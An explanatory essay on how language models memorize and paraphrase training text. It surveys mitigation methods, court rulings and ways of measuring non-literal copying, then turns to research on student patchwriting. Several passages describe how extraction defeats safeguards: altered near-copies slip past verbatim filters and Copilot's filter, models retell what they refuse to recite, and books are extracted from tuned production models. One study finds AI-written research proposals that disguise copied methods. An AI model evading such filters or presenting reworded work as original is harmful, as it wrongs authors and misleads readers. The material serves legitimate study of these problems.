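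In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its hidden states as it generates text. To find where to adjust, they compare the probability the model gives each token with the probability from a reference model that has seen the text less. Large differences mark tokens the model could hardly have guessed without having seen the text. In their example, both models easily predict "is" after "phone number", but only the model trained on the number can supply its digits.

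Zhang and colleagues define memorization as exact reproduction, so they don't target paraphrases. Their example also suggests that the correction could introduce factual errors. In the pier sentence, "eleven" is the sort of word that a model can't guess. If the correction changed it to "twelve", the sentence would no longer match the source, but it would be false.

### Blocking repeated runs as the model writes

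In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (October 2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter designed to block all verbatim copies and showed that training text still got through in altered form.

Before the model outputs each token, the MemFree filter checks whether that token would complete a run of a set length, such as ten tokens, that occurs in the training data. If so, MemFree rules the token out and the model picks another. To make the check fast, MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a match where there is none but never misses one. For an 800-gigabyte training collection, an index of the runs that occurred more than once took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

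The models produced near-copies without being asked to. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or used a synonym, then continued the passage. This is expected, because when the program forbids the most likely token, the next most likely is often a close substitute, and the text so far still resembles the memorized passage enough to make the passage's next words likely too. Three well-placed changes would get the whole 32-word pier sentence past a ten-word limit.

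Ippolito and colleagues concluded that blocking exact matches is necessary but not sufficient, and that a definition of memorization should also cover outputs that are similar in meaning, though they acknowledged that this is hard to define. Their own looser measure, a BLEU score above 0.75, found up to twice as much memorization as exact matching did, but they warned that it could both overcount and undercount. Most of the methods in this section came later, but their developers still mainly report matching words.

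### Refusals and output filters

An output filter can also check the text after the model writes it. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that ordinary requests for the same code in a slightly different style could get past it. A filter with that limit would catch the 173-character pier sentence but not its near-verbatim version.

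Refusals work differently because they depend on what the user requests. A model that declines to recite a chapter will often retell it if asked. Refusals could in principle cover requests for close paraphrase too, but the developer would have to distinguish these from requests for summaries, which are usually harmless. Refusals also don't prevent passages from appearing in answers to unrelated requests.

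### Near access-freeness, a stricter aim

All of these methods begin with the source's words or with a list of texts to forget. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, began instead with a comparison. For each copyrighted work C, imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every possible output y,

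log₂[ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

In other words, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely from p as from the model that never saw the work. (They also allow a version that limits the average difference.) The same limit applies to any group of outputs taken together, including everything substantially similar to C:

p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(copy of C | x)

This is much stricter than a limit on matching words, because the group can include every close paraphrase. A model that had never seen the pier investigation, or anything based on it, would have almost no chance, say one in a quintillion, of coming up with the eleven years, the contractor and the two coats of paint. With k at 20, the real model's chance could be at most about a million times higher, or one in a trillion.

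Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and combines the two so that an output likely under only one of them becomes unlikely. The more the two models' probabilities overlap, the smaller k is. If half of their probability overlaps on a prompt, k for that prompt is at most 1. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) adapts the idea to existing models. It pairs a strong model with a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text, and limits how far the combined output may diverge from the safe model's over a whole response.

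Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, collects the objections to near access-freeness and adds a serious one. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so a user can extract a whole work by taking a little of it with each of many prompts. Cohen also proves that, for some training procedures, a model built by the splitting method can reproduce a work verbatim when the prompt contains only the work's ideas. The training procedure in the proof is contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't copy verbatim.

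There are legal objections too. Katherine Lee, Cooper and James Grimmelmann point out that someone who copied a plaintiff's work can't escape liability by showing that another source would have supplied the same text. Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to a mathematical property like those used for privacy. Cohen thinks they are right but are attacking a claim that Vyas and colleagues didn't make.

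The practical objection may matter most. The safe model must not be trained on the work in any form, so a developer would have to find every reprint, long quotation and retelling of it in trillions of words. If one rewritten version of the pier story stayed in that data, the safe model could also generate the story, and the guarantee would no longer rule out that output.

Cohen's alternative compares the real model with one trained without the work or anything derived from it. If a user would be very unlikely to produce a copy with the second model, the same user should also be unlikely to produce one with the real model. This protects people who copy unwittingly, while leaving those who set out to copy responsible for the result. Cohen proves that differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single item, provides this protection, but only if the training data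 have no more than one item derived from each work. Meeting that condition still requires finding the retellings.

### Whether the text is still there

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a base model, straight from its main training, and as an instruction-tuned version for use as an assistant. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared how much of the same books the two versions reproduced. They measured coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words that the model reproduced. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model. In the instruction-tuned version it was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and some of that will be five-word stock phrases. Liu and colleagues later recovered much of the missing text from the instruction-tuned version, so it must still have been in the weights.

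Together with the ParaPO switch, this is strong evidence that training a model to behave differently can hide memorized text without removing it. This evidence applies less to deduplication and the goldfish loss, which act before the model has memorized the passage.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that what stays in a model mostly doesn't matter if it never comes out. They would prefer a model that trained on your data but comes with a guarantee not to reveal private facts about you over one that never trained on your data but might reveal such facts. They think developers should offer statistical guarantees about output, such as a limit on how often a model emits harmful text.

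There are good reasons to distrust guarantees about weights. Two models with almost the same weights can behave differently, and a developer can fabricate a training record in which the deleted data seem to play no part. Even retraining from scratch without a text doesn't ensure that the model won't produce it. In the pier investigation, for example, a model that had never seen the newspaper could still learn the whole story from the newspaper's rivals.

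A guarantee about a model's output covers only the kinds of copying it defines as bad. A promise that a model will recite 50 words in a row less than once in a million answers would be easy to understand but would not cover paraphrase. To cover non-literal copying, developers would need a reliable way to measure it, which tests such as CopyBench attempt to provide. The guarantees that Alkhatib and colleagues describe also depend on future prompts resembling the ones used for testing and on the model staying the same. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so what remains in those weights still matters.

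### Whether the weights are a copy

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled differently on whether a model contains copies of its training data.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. As Scharrenberg and Sun summarize the decision, a Munich court held that memorizing the lyrics in the weights was itself an act of reproduction, whether the model stored them explicitly or as probabilities. The court found that the European copyright exception for text and data mining covers only copying data to prepare it for analysis. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who typed the prompts, because OpenAI chose the training data and designed the model. By contrast, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

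The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the lyrics did come out of ChatGPT. Lemley and Cooper draw the line in a similar place. They say a model contains a copy of a work if it simply replicates the work on request, but probably doesn't if it only has information from which it could assemble the work in response to particular prompts. The US Copyright Office takes the broader view that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy because the weights are fixed in a physical medium. Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case for this.

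By the Copyright Office's reasoning, both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B contain copies of the books, since instruction tuning left the text in the weights. Under the ease-of-extraction test that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to use, the base model might contain a copy of a novel while the instruction-tuned version does not. Methods like ParaPO would then have considerable legal value to a developer, whether or not they helped the novelist.

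### Whether verbatim memorization deserves the attention

Some researchers think the field worries too much about recitation. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either the memorization of training data or cryptographic protection for users' chats. They argue that people lose more privacy in other ways, for example when companies keep their conversations, when AI agents pass on what they have read, or when a model infers someone's location from harmless-looking posts. Mireshghallah has also worked on memorization, as a co-author of both *ParaPO* and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

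Their case is about privacy. As Vyas and colleagues point out, a model that reveals a medical diagnosis does the same harm however it words the disclosure, whereas copyright depends on the form of expression. But two of the concerns about copying, credit and lost readers, are more like privacy in this respect.

Recitation still deserves some attention because it is the clearest evidence that a model retains a particular work, and because most of what can be copied from a song lyric is its words. But a developer who stops a model from reciting a news investigation may have dealt with the least important part of the copying.

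## Measuring copying that does not repeat the words

Counts of matching words can't show whether a model has stopped copying or started paraphrasing. Looser measures can catch a paraphrase, but they also flag more texts that resemble each other by coincidence. A useful test has to detect shared content and rule out coincidence.

### From matching words to matching meaning

The strictest common measure is the longest run of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L is looser because it allows gaps. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order:

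ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here LCS is the number of words in that list, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. (Some researchers divide by the length of the source alone.)

Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Researchers often count characters or tokens instead of words.

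The table applies all three measures to another invented sentence about the pier: "The inspector warned the board twice, but it kept the ferry running."

| Version | Wording | Longest shared run | ROUGE-L | Edit similarity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim | The inspector warned the board twice, yet it kept the boat running. | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Same |
| Close paraphrase | A surveyor cautioned port officials two times, yet they let boats sail. | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
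| Changed fact | The inspector warned the board twice, so it kept the ferry docked. | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Opposite decision |

The near-verbatim version replaces "but" and "ferry" and keeps the other ten words in order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 10 / (12 + 12), or 0.83. Two replacements turn one sentence into the other, so the edit similarity is 1 − 2/12, which is also 0.83. The close paraphrase scores 0 on every measure, although it contains the same two warnings and the same decision. The last sentence scores as high as the near-verbatim version, although the board does the opposite in it.

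Length affects the scores too. If a model recited the source sentence exactly and then added twelve words of its own, ROUGE-L would fall to 0.67 and edit similarity to 0.5.

To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which is trained to convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

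Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, show that the amount of copying found can depend heavily on the measure used. They had OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public, generate questions and answers, and looked for the closest match to each in the training data. One output repeated an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed most of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. Its edit similarity to the original was 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for approximate memorization, but its embedding score was 0.986. They estimate that string matching finds at most a tenth of the training data that can be extracted this way.

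But the embedding scores started from a high baseline. When Barbero and colleagues prompted the model with only the marker that separates documents, its outputs had an average best-match score of 0.857. They counted a text as memorized if it scored above 0.95, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. That leaves a fairly narrow range for distinguishing a retained question from another question of the same type.

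Zhang and colleagues tested a method of adjusting a model's hidden states. With a weak adjustment, exact recitation fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the source without reproducing it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The model may have started paraphrasing, but some of the rise could also be outputs that used to be exact and now differ by a few words. They warn that this measure doesn't separate leaked information from legitimate similarity.

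### CopyBench

With fiction, researchers can compare something more specific than overall meaning, namely what happens and to whom. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, built what they believe was the first test of non-literal copying by language models. (Chen later led the work on ParaPO.)

In the literal test, a model continues a 200-word passage from one of 16 novels. The output counts as copied if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book is above 0.8.

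The non-literal test covers 118 copyrighted novels. Chen and colleagues took plot summaries of the novels from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides, and had GPT-4 turn each one into a list of about twenty events and a list of characters. For *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the events include Atticus agreeing to defend Tom Robinson and Boo Radley saving the children from Bob Ewell. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a story based on an early event and asked it to write an original story.

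The researchers used a smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, to check whether each listed event occurred in the generated story. For characters, they searched for exact matches of first names, last names and aliases, excluding anyone the prompt had already named. A story counts as copying events if it contains more than five of the listed events, and as copying characters if it contains more than three of the characters.

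The results, in percent of prompts:

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, told not to copy | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with the MemFree filter | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
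| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The columns use different books and thresholds, so comparisons across columns mean little. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell by four fifths, from about 45 to 9 of 2,274 prompts. Event copying more than doubled, from about 27 to 60 of 1,770 prompts, and character copying tripled. GPT-4 also answered factual questions about the books somewhat better. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI had suppressed literal copying in a model that had learned the plots better, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

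The MemFree filter, which blocks runs of words found in the source, gives cleaner evidence because it changes nothing else about the model. It nearly eliminated literal copying by Llama 3 70B but made almost no difference to its copying of events and characters. Telling the model not to copy barely affected any of these three kinds of copying.

Instruction tuning worked much better on Llama 3 70B, where it cut event copying by 82% and character copying by 73%. So training can reduce non-literal copying, at least on this test. Meta hasn't published the tuning data, so the reason for the drop is unclear. The tuned model may be better at following a request for an original story. But Mixtral's event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0% after tuning, even though its literal copying nearly disappeared.

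When Chen and colleagues compared the event checker with human readers on 82 stories, about a third of the events it reported were not in the stories, and it missed 13% of the events that were. The name search was much more accurate. The event checker's errors make the absolute rates of event copying doubtful, but they should matter less when comparing the same model with and without a filter.

All of these models are now old, and the newest OpenAI model in the table, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from April 2024. Evidence from later models is less systematic. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Besides long near-verbatim passages, the outputs from all four models often contained other text that reused the book's plot elements, themes and character names. That conclusion rests on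 a brief reading of the outputs, and the paper gives no rate. The prompts were also designed to extract a book, whereas CopyBench used prompts for an original story.

*ISACL* (2025) describes a detector that uses CopyBench's material and the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether the model is about to copy. The detector was less accurate for non-literal copying than for literal copying, though it also had less data on non-literal copying to learn from.

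### Coincidence

Two stories can share events or characters even if neither author has read the other. An orphan who discovers a hidden talent and leaves for a strange school could come from dozens of children's books. A detective story will probably include someone who finds a body and a suspect who lies about where they were that night.

Shared character names can also be a misleading measure of copying. CopyBench's character list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Arthur, Tom, Jack and Bob, so a story about four unrelated men with those names would exceed the threshold. A retelling that renamed every character would score zero.

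The weakest models in CopyBench give a rough idea of how often stories match by coincidence. Llama 2 7B recited almost nothing, and it exceeded the event threshold in 0.2% of its stories and the character threshold in 1.7%. Coincidence probably doesn't produce many more matches than that, although a weak model's stories may match less often because they are less coherent. So coincidence could account for all of GPT-3.5's character copying (1.4%), but probably not all of GPT-4's (4.5%).

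Factual writing is harder to test for copying because accurate accounts of the same events have to agree. If the harbor board ignored two warnings, every competent report will include that. A mistake, or a detail that only one source has, would be a better sign of copying. If the newspaper had printed "eleven years" when the truth was twelve, a chatbot that also wrote "eleven" almost certainly got it from the newspaper or from someone who had copied it.

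### A model that never saw the source

The most reliable way to separate copying from coincidence is to give the same prompts to a second model that is as similar as possible but has never seen the source. Near access-freeness turns this comparison into a limit on what a model may do, but researchers can also use it simply to measure copying. For any feature of an output, the part that needs explaining is

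excess = P(feature | model trained on the source) − P(feature | model trained without it)

In an invented example, researchers ask two such models for 1,000 stories each about corrupt harbor officials. Officials ignore a safety warning in 400 stories from the model trained on the pier investigation and in 390 from the other. In 30 stories from the first model and none from the second, officials pay a contractor twice to paint over cracks. This detail is much better evidence of copying, even though it appears in only 3% of the first model's stories, because the ignored warning is mostly a stock plot.

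*Anchored Decoding* uses a score that controls well for coincidental resemblance. If r is the amount of copying by the ordinary model, s the amount by the safe model, and m the amount with the method in use, the score is (r − m)/(r − s). A score of 1 means the output resembles the books no more than the safe model's output does by chance. The method's best score was about 0.75. However, all six measures in the score count matching words, so it would hardly register a close paraphrase.

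Even an exact match can mislead unless it is compared with the output of a model that did not train on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. When stricter filters also removed partial matches, that share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model could also complete a significant share of the sequences it had not seen.

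Some of the surviving sequences were predictable, such as counting. Others had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, so the new models had been trained on slightly different versions of them. Near-duplicates are a problem for any control, but especially in tests of paraphrase, because a single rewrite of the pier investigation left in the second model's data could bring the excess close to zero.

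### Planting one of two paraphrases

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by inserting the text themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on the same web text, but added passages to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose which passages to add and how many times to include each one, from 1 to 256.

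In one test, researchers used pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words, taken from news stories, Wikipedia and questions on the website Quora. They inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training data and later checked which of the two the model considered more probable. A model that had learned only the meaning would favor the inserted sentence about half the time. The models favored it more often than that after as few as four copies. Because the choice of sentence was random, the preference must come from training on it.

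This is good evidence that a model can retain a particular wording after a few repetitions, well before it can recite the passage. With Wikipedia passages, for instance, an 8-billion-parameter model's probabilities showed a clear effect at four copies, but exact recitation showed no effect until sixteen. The test doesn't measure whether a model paraphrases what it has read, because the researchers only compared two probabilities and didn't have the model generate any text.

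Wei and colleagues came closer to measuring this kind of copying in another experiment. They inserted biographies of invented people into the training data, and for some models they replaced the repeated copies with varied paraphrases. The models trained on paraphrases could still supply the people's personal details. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases supplied these details from a name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. So forty rewrites of the pier investigation may teach a model its facts better than forty reprints would.

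### Code that does the same thing

Researchers can test for copied content more objectively in computer code, because they can run two programs and see whether both do the same thing. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models some code from their training data, ending with the opening line of a function, and had them write the rest of the function. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results.

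They count a function x as functionally memorized if it meets three conditions:

- The model's version behaves like x on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text is not close to x, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
- A reference model's version behaves like x on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The reference model is usually an earlier stage of the same model, from before it trained on the code in question. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a differently structured function with the same logic. Its output matched the original's on 80% of inputs, while the output of the reference model's version matched on none.

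Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the OLMo 3 32B functions that the behavior test flagged. Two thirds of the functions that text comparison flagged didn't behave like the original. The control also mattered, because the reference model reproduced the behavior of up to 6.3% of functions in one language, and some of those matches were probably just the obvious way to write the function.

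The control is imperfect, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The later model had also trained on a great deal of other code, so better general programming ability may explain some cases. But the predictors of functional memorization are consistent with models learning logic from repeated rewrites. For Python, functions that the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for other functions. The reproduced functions had an average of fewer than one near-duplicate with similar text. Ordinary deduplication would have left nearly all of the rewrites in place.

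Running code to check whether two functions do the same thing takes two to five minutes per function, and prose has no equivalent test. The best quick substitute was to ask a language model, which caught 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. True matches made up about 2% of the sample, so in 10,000 functions the model would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. Roughly four in ten of its flags would therefore be wrong. A model judging paraphrased prose would have the same problem wherever copying is rare.

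### Reworded research ideas

Running a program or training a second model is not a practical way to detect copied scientific ideas, so Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples that the developers of two such systems had published to show what the systems could do. The experts assumed that each document was plagiarized, searched for its source, and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the document was completely original, 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works, and 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step.

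Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, scored 4 or 5 after Gupta and Pruthi had checked with the earlier papers' authors. The count rises to 18, or 36%, if cases where they couldn't reach those authors are included. In one proposal every step corresponded to a published method, but the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph", so a search for the paper's term would not have found the proposal. Reviewers in an earlier experiment had also missed the resemblance, probably because they were judging novelty, not looking for a source.

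Telling experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points, though the 24% already reflects those corrections. A bigger limitation is that the experts didn't examine human researchers' proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent and borrow methods, so the study can't show whether AI systems do so more often. It also doesn't show that the models had memorized the papers, because the system that wrote the new proposals began by retrieving related papers and may have reworded something it had just retrieved.

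Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect the copying. When the models had both the proposal and the original, they recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, GPT-4o's rate fell to 68.5% and Claude's to 51.3%. Gupta and Pruthi also ran 36 of the proposals through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and it detected none of the copying.

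Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%, and the figures don't measure how many original proposals the models would have wrongly flagged. But the drop from 89% suggests that finding the source is the harder part.

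## Testing for originality: what research on patchwriting shows

Someone who has found the source of a reworded text can compare the two and ask how much of the thinking is the second writer's. Composition scholars, who study how people learn to write, have done this with students' papers since the 1980s. Teachers tend to take new wording as a sign that a student understood the reading, and much of this research is about how often they are wrong.

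### Copying with the words changed

In 1986 Rebecca Moore Howard, a writing teacher at Colgate University, noticed that nine of the 26 students in one of her classes had built sentences out of their sources' phrases. She called this patchwriting, which *A Plagiarism Pentimento* (Howard, 1992) defines as copying a source, then dropping some words, changing the grammar or "plugging in one-for-one synonym-substitutes". This definition also fits the near-copies that language models produced when the MemFree filter blocked exact repetition.

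One of Howard's students had read a sentence by a writer named Davidson, who said that in the Ancient Near East myth could be "the spoken word which accompanied the performance of certain all-important religious rituals". The student mentioned Davidson by name and described ritual myths as concepts illustrated in speech that "are also accompanied by the performance of religious ceremonies". The student replaced "rituals" with "ceremonies", but Howard points out that the sentence still follows the structure of the second half of Davidson's. It also misstates Davidson's idea, which is that the myth is the words people speak during the ritual. In the student's version, the words only illustrate the myth.

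Howard thinks students patchwrite mainly because they don't yet understand the words and ideas they are working with, and that blending a source's phrases with their own helps them learn. In *Plagiarisms, Authorships, and the Academic Death Penalty* (1995), she argues that treating this as dishonesty would "ascribe criminality to an important stage in students' learning processes". She draws on Glynda Hull and Mike Rose, who studied a struggling student they called Tanya and saw her patchwriting as a step toward writing with authority. In *Patchwriting* (2015), Nelms writes that rewording a passage can help a student understand it and gives practice in the vocabulary and sentence patterns of a new field.

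### What a citation changes

Despite this defense, the university policy Howard proposes in the same 1995 article classes patchwriting as plagiarism whether or not the writer cites the source, and bans it from final drafts. Students who patchwrite would usually get help with the reading and a chance to revise. They would fail the course or face suspension only for trying to deceive. On this view, a citation credits the idea but doesn't permit the writer to reuse the source's phrasing. The student who credited Davidson, for example, still had to rewrite the sentence.

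The Council of Writing Program Administrators' *Defining and Avoiding Plagiarism* (2003) takes a middle position. The Council, an American association of people who run college writing courses, reserves "plagiarism" for deliberately using someone else's words or ideas without acknowledgment. Under this definition, students who try in good faith to credit a source, even clumsily, have misused it but haven't plagiarized. The citation matters much more here because it keeps the student out of the disciplinary system, though the sentence still needs work.

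Thomas Basbøll, who blogs about academic writing, thinks both positions let students off too easily. In *Patchwriting 2*, Basbøll (2014) accepts Howard's account of why students patchwrite but uses it to argue against her. Patchwriting may show that a student doesn't understand the source, but only to a teacher who catches it. Until then, it makes the student look familiar with ideas they haven't grasped. He concludes that patchwriting is always deceptive and that teachers should call it plagiarism. He would rather see a student use a concept in their own words and get it slightly wrong. A citation wouldn't answer this complaint, because patchwriting misleads the reader about the student's competence, not about where the idea came from.

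Basbøll is right about the effect on the reader, but the effect doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Nelms describes students whom the linguist Diane Pecorari interviewed about their writing in English, which was not their first language. One of them, Graciela, had learned that a paraphrase should keep the source's key words in their original order, to avoid changing the meaning by accident. Her patchwriting came from following this rule. That matters a great deal for whether to punish her, but much less for what a teacher can conclude from her paper, which is still poor evidence that she understood the reading.

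Howard later moved away from the word "plagiarism". Jamieson and Howard (2019), in *Rethinking the relationship between plagiarism and academic integrity*, would reserve "cheating" for offenses such as buying a paper and treat patchwriting as bad writing, like faulty grammar. They note that the rules have changed, and that many of the model paraphrases in American textbooks and style guides of the 1970s would now count as patchwriting. In a survey published in 1984, faculty and students both ranked copying a few sentences without a footnote twelfth in seriousness out of 14 offenses.

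### How often people patchwrite

Howard's 1986 figure came from a single class. Pecorari (2003) examined ten-page samples from the draft dissertations of 17 graduate students at British universities writing in English as a second language. Jamieson (2018), in *The Evolution of the Citation Project*, reports that 16 of the 17 students had at least one passage in which half or more of the words came from a source but were not in quotation marks.

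First-year students at an American university did much the same, which suggests that the problem is not limited to people learning English. Howard, Serviss and Rodrigue (2010), in *Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences*, studied 18 research papers from a required composition course. Sixteen contained patchwriting. None contained a summary, although the researchers would have counted even a single paragraph restated in fresh language at no more than half its length. The students worked from individual sentences, which they quoted, paraphrased, copied or patchwrote.

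The Citation Project repeated the study on a larger scale. *Reading and Engaging Sources* (Jamieson, 2013) describes how researchers collected papers by 174 first-year students at 16 American colleges and universities, took up to five pages from each, and found all 930 sources cited in them. Coders read the sources and classified each of the 1,911 citations. They counted a restatement as patchwriting if it stayed close to the source's language or syntax, and as summary if it shortened at least three consecutive sentences by at least half.

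| How the student used the source | Share of 1,911 citations | Share of 174 papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation, marked as such | 41.5% | 91.4% |
| Exact copying, cited but without quotation marks | 4.3% | 19.0% |
| Patchwriting | 16.0% | 52.3% |
| Paraphrase | 31.9% | 77.6% |
| Summary | 6.3% | 40.8% |

Patchwriting makes up a modest share of the citations but appears in more than half of the papers. If we leave out quotations, exact copies and summaries, about a third of the remaining citations are patchwriting, so students who tried to paraphrase failed about one time in three. The true rate may be higher, because the coders started from citations and would have missed passages without them.

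The project's best-known finding, that 94% of citations drew on only one or two sentences of the source, counts every citation that wasn't a summary. Nearly half of these are quotation or exact copying, which usually involves only a sentence or two, whoever the writer is. The 94% would also seem to include a student's restatement of three sentences at nearly full length, since the definition of paraphrase sets no limit on length. It may be fairer to count only the 1,035 citations where students put the source into other words. They summarized in 120 of those, or about 12%, which is still low, especially since some of their courses had required practice summaries.

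Other findings suggest shallow reading. Forty-six percent of citations were to the first page of the source and 77% to the first three, and the students cited more than half of the sources only once. Experts cite first pages too, because authors put their main claims there, but they usually cite the rest of the source as well.

Even people who paraphrase well sometimes patchwrite. Miguel Roig, a psychologist, gave 196 students a paragraph and asked them to paraphrase it as they would for a college paper, without plagiarizing. According to Jamieson, 46% reproduced most or all of a sentence with at most trivial changes, and 68% kept at least one exact run of five or more words. Roig later tested psychology professors with a difficult text from outside their field, and 22% of them patchwrote, though they could presumably summarize a paper in their own field without trouble. Patchwriting seems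 to depend at least as much on how hard the text is for the writer as on the writer's general ability.

Casey Keck, a linguist, replaced the division between patchwriting and paraphrase with a scale. In *The Use of Paraphrase in Summary Writing* (2006), Keck analyzed summaries by 79 students writing in their first language and 74 writing in their second, and sorted their paraphrases into four grades: Near Copy, Minimal Revision, Moderate Revision and Substantial Revision. Keck later revisited the comparison and found that the two groups had chosen many of the same excerpts to include. So two students can agree about what matters in a text but differ in how much they reword it. The scale grades only the rewording, so a writer can raise a paraphrase's grade somewhat by swapping in synonyms.

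This is one reason not to assume that students who patchwrite don't understand their sources. The coders examined papers and didn't test the students' understanding. One student in the Citation Project patchwrote a sentence from a web page, reusing 27 of its 41 words, but paraphrased the same page well elsewhere in the paper. Jamieson also cites an older study by Peter Winograd, who observed that students who summarize badly may still know what is important in a text. Some may just be in a hurry. The research is good evidence that students often write from single sentences, but weaker evidence of what they are thinking when they do.

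### One passage, three ways

Here is another invented passage from the pier investigation: "Divers first found rot in the east pier's pilings after a winter storm. The harbor board filed their report away and told passengers that the landing was safe. It ordered repairs only when its insurer threatened to cancel the policy."

| Version | Wording | Words (source: 40) | Longest run shared with the source |
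|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwriting | Divers initially discovered decay in the east pier's pilings following a storm in winter. The harbor board filed away their report and informed passengers that the landing was secure. It ordered repairs only once its insurer threatened to end the policy. | 41 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | From divers who went down after a storm one winter, the port authority learned that the pier's supports were rotting. It shelved their findings and assured the public there was no danger, until the prospect of losing its insurance made it pay for the work. | 45 | 2 |
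| Summary | The port authority ignored rot in its pier until its insurance was at risk. | 14 | 2 |

A teacher comparing these with the source would look at the sentences before the words. The patchwriting has three sentences, as the source does, each with the same subject and verb in the same place. It replaces single words, sometimes with slightly wrong ones, such as "secure" for a landing that passengers wanted to know was safe. The paraphrase combines the second and third sentences and changes how the parts of each relate. Both keep technical or unavoidable terms, which a teacher wouldn't object to. Nelms similarly says that in an acceptable paraphrase, the shared words are mostly isolated and common, and the sentence structures differ from the source's.

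The summary's "until" connects the rot in the first sentence of the source with the insurance in the last. No single sentence of the source makes that connection, and the other two versions don't need it. Someone rewriting the passage one sentence at a time would have no reason to make it. This is why composition teachers value summary so highly, and why its absence from the 18 papers worried Howard and her colleagues. A summary doesn't prove understanding, though, since a student can copy one from the abstract on a paper's first page.

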